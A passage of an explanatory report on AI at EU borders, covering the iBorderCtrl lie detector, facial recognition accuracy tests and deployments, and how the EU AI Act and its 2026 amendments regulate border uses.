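The developers and the Commission both defended iBorderCtrl. The Commission's defence was that the project was research and that any use would need a careful assessment first. That was legally correct, but some partners hoped for more. One project document that AlgorithmWatch obtained includes the aim to "move beyond research outcomes and onto real products on the market". *EU project iBorderCtrl* (2021) reports on a communications plan whose blacked-out passages Breyer had made legible. According to the plan, legal reforms might be necessary before border authorities could use the results, and the project should approach members of parliament, the Commission and police. The EU then spent about €8 million on a follow-up project, TRESSPASS, which answered "Yes, in the general sense" to a question on its website about whether it examined lie detectors.

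The other defence was that the software only advises. "It provides a risk score," Keeley Crockett, one of the developers, said in a video quoted in Eurasia Review's *EU Set To Test AI Guards To Protect External Borders*, and a guard then takes over. But a guard who sees a score of 48 can't check the reason for it, because not even the developers know which combination of movements produced it. An official who receives an ETIAS flag can at least look up the indicator and compare it with the application. The guard can only ignore the score, which then adds nothing, or trust it without being able to explain why.

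### How remote biometric identification works

Facial recognition raises different issues, partly because it works much better. A camera films people as they pass, and software finds each face and converts it into a template, a list of numbers representing its features. The system compares the template with those in a database, such as a police watchlist, and reports a possible match if the similarity exceeds a threshold the operator has set. With a lower threshold, the system finds more of the people on the list but also flags more people who aren't on it.

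An airport passport gate usually only checks that a traveller matches the photograph in their passport. The traveller knows about the check, stands in front of the camera and has claimed an identity. Remote identification has to search a whole database to find out whose face the camera has captured, and every additional entry is another chance of a false match.

Live systems search for a match while people are still in view, so an officer can stop them at once. A coastguard could use one to intercept a person on a beach. Retrospective systems search stored footage hours or months later. Investigators could use one to work out who had been on a boat or who had helped its passengers.

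The best recent public tests come from British policing. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the live facial recognition system of two police forces. At the recommended threshold, the system identified 89% of the people on the watchlist and, with a watchlist of 10,000 faces, wrongly flagged about one passer-by in 6,000. At that rate, a million travellers would trigger about 170 false alerts, compared with 249,750 in the lie detector example. The laboratory found no significant difference between ethnic groups at that threshold, but more false alerts for Black people at lower ones.

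Its tests of a retrospective search tool, which the Home Office published in December 2025, were much less reassuring. At one setting, searches for people who were not in the database returned a false match for 0.04% of white subjects, 4% of Asian subjects and 5.5% of Black subjects. Accuracy evidently depends on the product and the threshold, and figures from British streets do not measure how a camera would perform on a wet coast at night. Still, campaigners cannot dismiss this technology as pseudo-science.

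### Cameras at airports and in camps

In early 2017, Belgium's federal police tried live facial recognition with four cameras at Brussels Airport, an entry point to the Schengen area. They suspended the trial because it produced too many false alarms. In 2019, the country's supervisor of police data found that the system was still partly active and ordered the police to stop using it.

In Greece, the migration ministry installed two systems in reception camps on the Aegean islands. Centaur combines cameras and drones with software intended to spot unusual movement, while Hyperion controls entry and exit with identity cards and fingerprints. The Greek data protection authority fined the ministry €175,000 in April 2024, chiefly because it had not properly assessed the risks and had cooperated poorly with the inquiry. Neither system identifies faces at a distance, but adding facial recognition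 would be a much smaller step than building a new system, because the cameras are already there and residents have to pass them to reach their beds.

Other border projects come close to remote biometric identification. The EU's Entry/Exit System is biometric but not remote, because it records a facial image and four fingerprints from visitors standing at a desk or kiosk. Biometric Update's *Veridos to head a new EU-funded research project on border control* describes D4FLY, a project meant to reduce fraud by verifying travellers' identities while they keep walking. A camera that can verify a moving traveller could also be used to search for one, given a different database.

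None of these cases involved scanning a whole border area for faces, and only the Brussels trial clearly used live remote identification. The campaigners were mostly asking lawmakers to ban the practice before it spread.

### Who would benefit, and who would stay away?

Authorities want facial recognition to find wanted criminals and missing people, including trafficked children, and to catch travellers who use someone else's identity. The European Parliamentary Research Service sees "clear benefits" in the careful use of AI at borders. A guard cannot memorise 10,000 faces, and even a small chance of finding a missing child may justify some false alerts.

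But not all of these aims require remote identification. Comparing a traveller's face with the passport photograph at a gate can reveal a borrowed passport. Checking a close-up scan against a database can reveal that someone has registered under two names. At official crossings, guards already stop travellers and can check their documents against lists of wanted and missing people. Cameras that identify people from afar add most where nobody is checking documents, such as on beaches, on forest paths and around camps, which is also where people on the move have the most to fear from them.

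The campaigners' main objection is mass surveillance. To find one person, remote biometric identification has to scan everyone who passes, including people not suspected of anything. People in a city can sometimes avoid the cameras by taking another street, but camp residents cannot. Residents may also fear that a match will lead to detention or deportation, which is reasonable where police use the same images to enforce immigration law. They might therefore avoid a clinic, a legal advice centre or a food distribution point with a camera outside. Researchers would struggle to measure this effect because people who stay away to avoid identification are also hard to find and interview.

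Consent is a weaker argument against remote biometric identification than against lie detectors, because nobody expects police to ask a fugitive's permission. Police do need a law that allows the search and a reason serious enough to justify scanning everyone else. A short search for a kidnapped child at one port could meet that test. Permanent cameras around a camp seem much less likely to meet it, since the people they scan most often are residents whom the authorities have already registered.

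## How much of this did the AI Act adopt?

The EU adopted none of the four bans in the form the campaigners wanted. The AI Act lets authorities use lie detectors, individual risk assessment and facial recognition at borders as high-risk systems. The duties for high-risk systems don't apply to software that only forecasts migration. Parliament proposed stricter rules in 2023, but in negotiations with the Council, which represents the member states' governments, it gave up the ones that mattered most at borders.

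### From proposal to law

The Commission's April 2021 proposal put polygraphs, software that detects a traveller's emotional state, and individual risk assessment on the high-risk list. It banned live remote biometric identification only for police in public spaces, with exceptions, and left out forecasting.

The European Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. According to its official summary, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, Parliament proposed banning emotion recognition in border management, policing, workplaces and education. It also proposed banning all use of live remote biometric identification in public spaces, and allowing searches of recorded footage only to prosecute serious crimes and with a court's permission. The summary does not mention forecasting, but Parliament's amendments added the prediction of migration movements and border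 crossings to the high-risk list. Parliament did not propose to ban either forecasting or the risk assessment of travellers.

Even Parliament's ban on emotion recognition might not have covered lie detectors. European Parliament (2023) widened the definition of emotion recognition to include software that infers "thoughts, states of mind or intentions", which fits them. But the ban itself mentioned only emotions, and Parliament kept polygraphs on the high-risk list, to the extent that other laws permitted them. A supplier could have argued that its product measured truthfulness, which is not an emotion.

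Campaigners noticed the shortfall immediately. In *Historic vote in the European Parliament* (2023), Access Now welcomed a "much-improved" law but complained in the headline that the ban on dangerous surveillance did not extend to migrants at the borders. Amnesty International's *EU* (2023) had a very similar headline.

Parliament and the Council reached an informal deal on 9 December 2023, according to the chronology on europeansources.info. Parliament approved the final text on 13 March 2024 and the Council on 21 May.

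| Demand for a ban | Commission, April 2021 | Parliament, June 2023 | Adopted Act, after the December 2023 deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting used to stop migration | Not covered | High-risk | Not covered |
| Risk assessment and profiling of travellers | High-risk | High-risk | High-risk |
| Emotion recognition and lie detectors at borders | High-risk | Emotion recognition banned, polygraphs high-risk | High-risk |
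| Remote biometric identification | Live use by police in public spaces banned, with exceptions; otherwise high-risk | Live use in public spaces banned; recorded footage only for serious crime; other identification at borders high-risk | Live use by police in public spaces banned, with exceptions; otherwise high-risk |

### Bans that stop short of the border

Article 5 of the *Artificial Intelligence Act*, which the European Parliament and the Council of the European Union adopted in 2024, restricts three practices similar to those the campaigners wanted banned.

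One of the Act's bans covers AI that predicts whether a person will commit a criminal offence based solely on profiling or personality traits. AI may still support a human assessment that already rests on objective facts linked to a crime. The word "solely" also leaves room for systems that use other evidence as well. The ban covers only criminal offences, whereas Parliament's version also included administrative ones. Some member states treat irregular entry or overstaying as administrative offences.

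The Commission confirmed the narrower reading in its guidelines on prohibited practices, published on 4 February 2025. The guidelines are not binding, as the Bundesnetzagentur notes in *Prohibited practices*. The AI Act Service Desk's *Migration, asylum and border control management*, a Commission information page, gives an example of how much remains legal under the Act. A system could infer from a named traveller's recent online searches that they are likely to migrate irregularly, and flag them to border guards. The Commission considers this high-risk, but it would be prohibited only if it also amounted to social scoring or to the banned kind of crime prediction.

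The AI Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons. A border agency therefore may not use AI to read its guards' emotions at work, but the ban does not cover guards who use it on travellers.

The AI Act bars police from using live biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces except to look for missing people and victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. National law must allow the use, and a judge or independent authority must normally approve it in advance. The list of crimes includes human trafficking but not migrant smuggling.

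Much therefore depends on whether a border is a publicly accessible space. The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, guide courts but do not create rules. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 19*, such spaces "should not include prisons or border control", but an airport can contain both public and non-public areas, and authorities must decide case by case. The ban therefore doesn't cover passport control, though it probably covers the check-in hall of the same airport. The recital lists forests as an example of public spaces, and a beach is probably one too, but a closed camp that only residents and staff may enter probably isn't.

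Even in a forest, the ban applies only to law enforcement, which the Act defines in terms of criminal offences and threats to public security. A patrol that scanned faces purely to find people without papers could claim to be controlling migration rather than fighting crime. That claim would be weaker where irregular entry is a crime. The ban would probably apply there, and the police could not rely on the exception for suspects because irregular entry is not on the list of serious crimes. The law is therefore least clear in the places where remote cameras would add most.

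### What the high-risk list covers

Annex III, point 7, lists four uses of AI in migration, asylum and border control. The headings in this table follow the summary by eu-LISA (2024), the agency that runs the EU's large migration databases, and the examples come from the AI Act Service Desk.

| Listed use | Example covered | Example not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Polygraphs and similar tools | Software that rates a traveller's credibility during an interview with a guard | Software that only transcribes or translates the interview |
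| Assessing the risk a person poses | Ranking visa applicants by how likely they are to overstay | Forecasting migration flows from aggregate data |
| Examining applications for asylum, visas and residence permits | Inferring an applicant's region of origin from recorded speech | Answering applicants' common questions |
| Detecting, recognising or identifying people, except when verifying travel documents | Live facial recognition at a crossing point, or surveillance towers that alert patrols | Finding people in distress solely for search and rescue |

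ETIAS raises the question of whether simple screening rules count as AI, and the examples help answer it. Suppose an AI system works out overstaying rates by route and season, and ordinary software then applies those rates to named travellers. Neither would be high-risk alone, because the AI produces only statistics and the other software isn't AI. But the AI Act Service Desk classes the combination as high-risk because its purpose is to assess individuals.

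Forecasting falls outside the high-risk list because its output does not concern an identifiable person. This is odd from the campaigners' point of view, because a tower that spots a group approaching the border and alerts a patrol is high-risk, but software that helps a border agency decide where to build the tower is free of the duties that apply to high-risk systems, even if its forecasts are poor. The identifiable-person test also does not address group discrimination, the danger the EU's data protection supervisor saw in the asylum agency's social media reports.

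The Commission could partly fix this without reopening the whole Act. It can add uses to the high-risk list if they fall within an area already listed, such as migration, and pose comparable risks. It cannot add bans this way, because those need new legislation.

### Exceptions for border authorities

Even where the high-risk duties apply, several are weaker for migration authorities than for other users, and some systems escape them altogether.

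The Act does not cover systems that a state uses exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a coastguard also uses its national security cameras for ordinary migration control, the Act applies to that use. But governments have wide discretion over what they call national security and publish little about it, so outsiders would find it hard to challenge a false claim. Statewatch's *Cop out*, a study of the Act's security exemptions, notes that police and border forces are already investigating or using AI, and mentions Swedish tests of facial recognition at some borders.

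The Act also allows secrecy about systems it clearly covers. Most high-risk systems are registered in a public EU database, but those for policing, migration, asylum and border control go into a closed section that only the Commission and certain supervisory authorities can read. Journalists and campaigners therefore cannot look up which countries have bought lie detectors. Entries in the closed section also omit the summary of the fundamental rights assessment that other public bodies must file. An authority must still tell people when a high-risk system helps to decide their case, although police have more room to withhold this.

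The AI Act also requires two competent people to separately verify a match from remote biometric identification before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement in policing, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. A waiver would reduce the staff needed at a busy crossing, but it would also remove a check on a technology that can produce more false matches for some ethnic groups than for others.

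The last exception is for large EU databases, including ETIAS, the Entry/Exit System and Eurodac, which holds asylum seekers' fingerprints. AI components that enter service in these databases before 2 August 2027 do not have to comply until 31 December 2030. ETIAS has been delayed repeatedly, and if its AI components enter service after the cut-off, they would not qualify for the extra time.

The Act does not cover exports. A European company may sell a government outside the EU a system that Article 5 prohibits, as long as nobody uses the system or its results inside the EU. Parliament's 2023 position would have banned European providers from making such sales, but the final text omits the ban. This gap matters for Palestinians, as 7amleh's paper on the Act argued, and for people whom the EU's neighbours stop on their way to Europe.

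### A dangerous precedent, or enough protection?

In March 2024 the #ProtectNotSurveil coalition called the Act a dangerous precedent. It objected that lawmakers had given police, migration and national security authorities separate, weaker rules. It also pointed out that lawmakers had banned emotion recognition and some profiling as too harmful in other settings, but not in migration.

The comparison is fair for emotion recognition. The Act's recitals justify that ban by citing the technology's weak scientific basis, its risk of discrimination, and the imbalance of power between employer and worker or school and pupil. All three reasons apply at least as well to an asylum seeker questioned by a border guard. Governments may have had security reasons for treating borders differently, but those reasons don't make the technology more reliable.

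Defenders of the Act can reply that a high-risk label does not make a system lawful. Point 7, in the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, covers these systems only "in so far as their use is permitted under relevant Union or national law". Another recital makes the same point about polygraphs. A border agency would still need a legal basis for its lie detector, and data protection law restricts the use of biometric data. Asylum law requires officials to examine each application individually and gives applicants a right to appeal. Recital 60, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, rules out using AI to evade the Refugee Convention or to return people to danger, although a recital alone gives nobody a right to sue.

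Before first using a high-risk system, a public authority must also set out who it will affect, how it could harm them, who will oversee it and what will happen if something goes wrong. The authority must send the result to the supervisory authority, which for border systems will usually be a data protection regulator. The supplier must state how accurate the system is and, where relevant, for which groups it performs differently. If this rule had applied to iBorderCtrl as a finished product, at least its users would have received figures that the public never obtained.

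The figures might not have been independent, however. Outside bodies assess some of the biometric systems listed in Annex III, while suppliers of the other systems check their own compliance. Anyone can complain to the supervisory authority about a suspected breach, but the final text omits Parliament's proposal for a separate right to take the authority to court if it ignored the complaint. A traveller may still be able to sue under national law, but probably won't if a patrol has already sent them back across the border.

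The defenders' case is stronger for risk assessment than for the other demands, because a supervisor who can inspect the data and results might detect discrimination that a rejected traveller could not prove. The case does not apply to forecasting, which the Act's duties do not cover.

### The rules in December 2026

Border authorities do not yet have to meet the high-risk duties. These were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards that suppliers were to follow. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that only one has been published since. The Commission proposed a delay in the Digital Omnibus of November 2025, and Parliament and the Council agreed. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) says the amending law entered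 into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties were due to apply.

| Date | What applies to AI at borders |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans in Article 5 |
| 2 August 2026 | Most general rules, including a duty to tell people when an authority uses emotion recognition on them, except in some criminal investigations |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for new systems on Annex III |
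| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for public authorities' older systems |
| 31 December 2030 | The Act's requirements for older AI components in large EU databases |

The delay is longer than sixteen months for some systems. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) treats a system as old if one unit of the same type and model was lawfully on the market or in service before the duties began, and its design has not changed significantly. If a supplier sells one AI lie detector in November 2027, border authorities could buy more of the same model in 2029 and would not have to comply until August 2030. Under the original dates, the supplier would have had to sell the first one before August 2026.

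The Omnibus left the list of migration uses and the databases' 2030 deadline unchanged. It added to Article 5 a ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, in force since 2 December 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, now lists nine prohibited practices. Lawmakers were therefore willing to extend the list of bans two years after they wrote it, but they did not add any migration uses.

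Lawmakers moved towards Domínguez de Olazábal's position on one point, the public registration of systems that providers exempt from the high-risk duties. She had criticised the plan to end it. The final law keeps it, though providers no longer have to summarise their reasons for the exemption. Keeping the registration does little for transparency at borders, because those entries remain in the closed section of the register.

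The European Commission is also writing guidelines on which systems count as high-risk. It consulted on its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which will not be binding, and planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026). No final version seems to have appeared by early December.

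Regulators can already act against prohibited practices. Companies risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but each country decides how far its own public authorities can be fined. The EU's data protection supervisor oversees EU bodies such as Frontex and can fine them up to €1.5 million for a prohibited practice. Most border systems are not prohibited, and the high-risk duties start only in December 2027, so regulators can enforce little of the Act against border authorities. For now, someone who objects to such a system has to rely mostly on data protection law, which the Greek regulator used in 2024 to fine the migration ministry over its camps.
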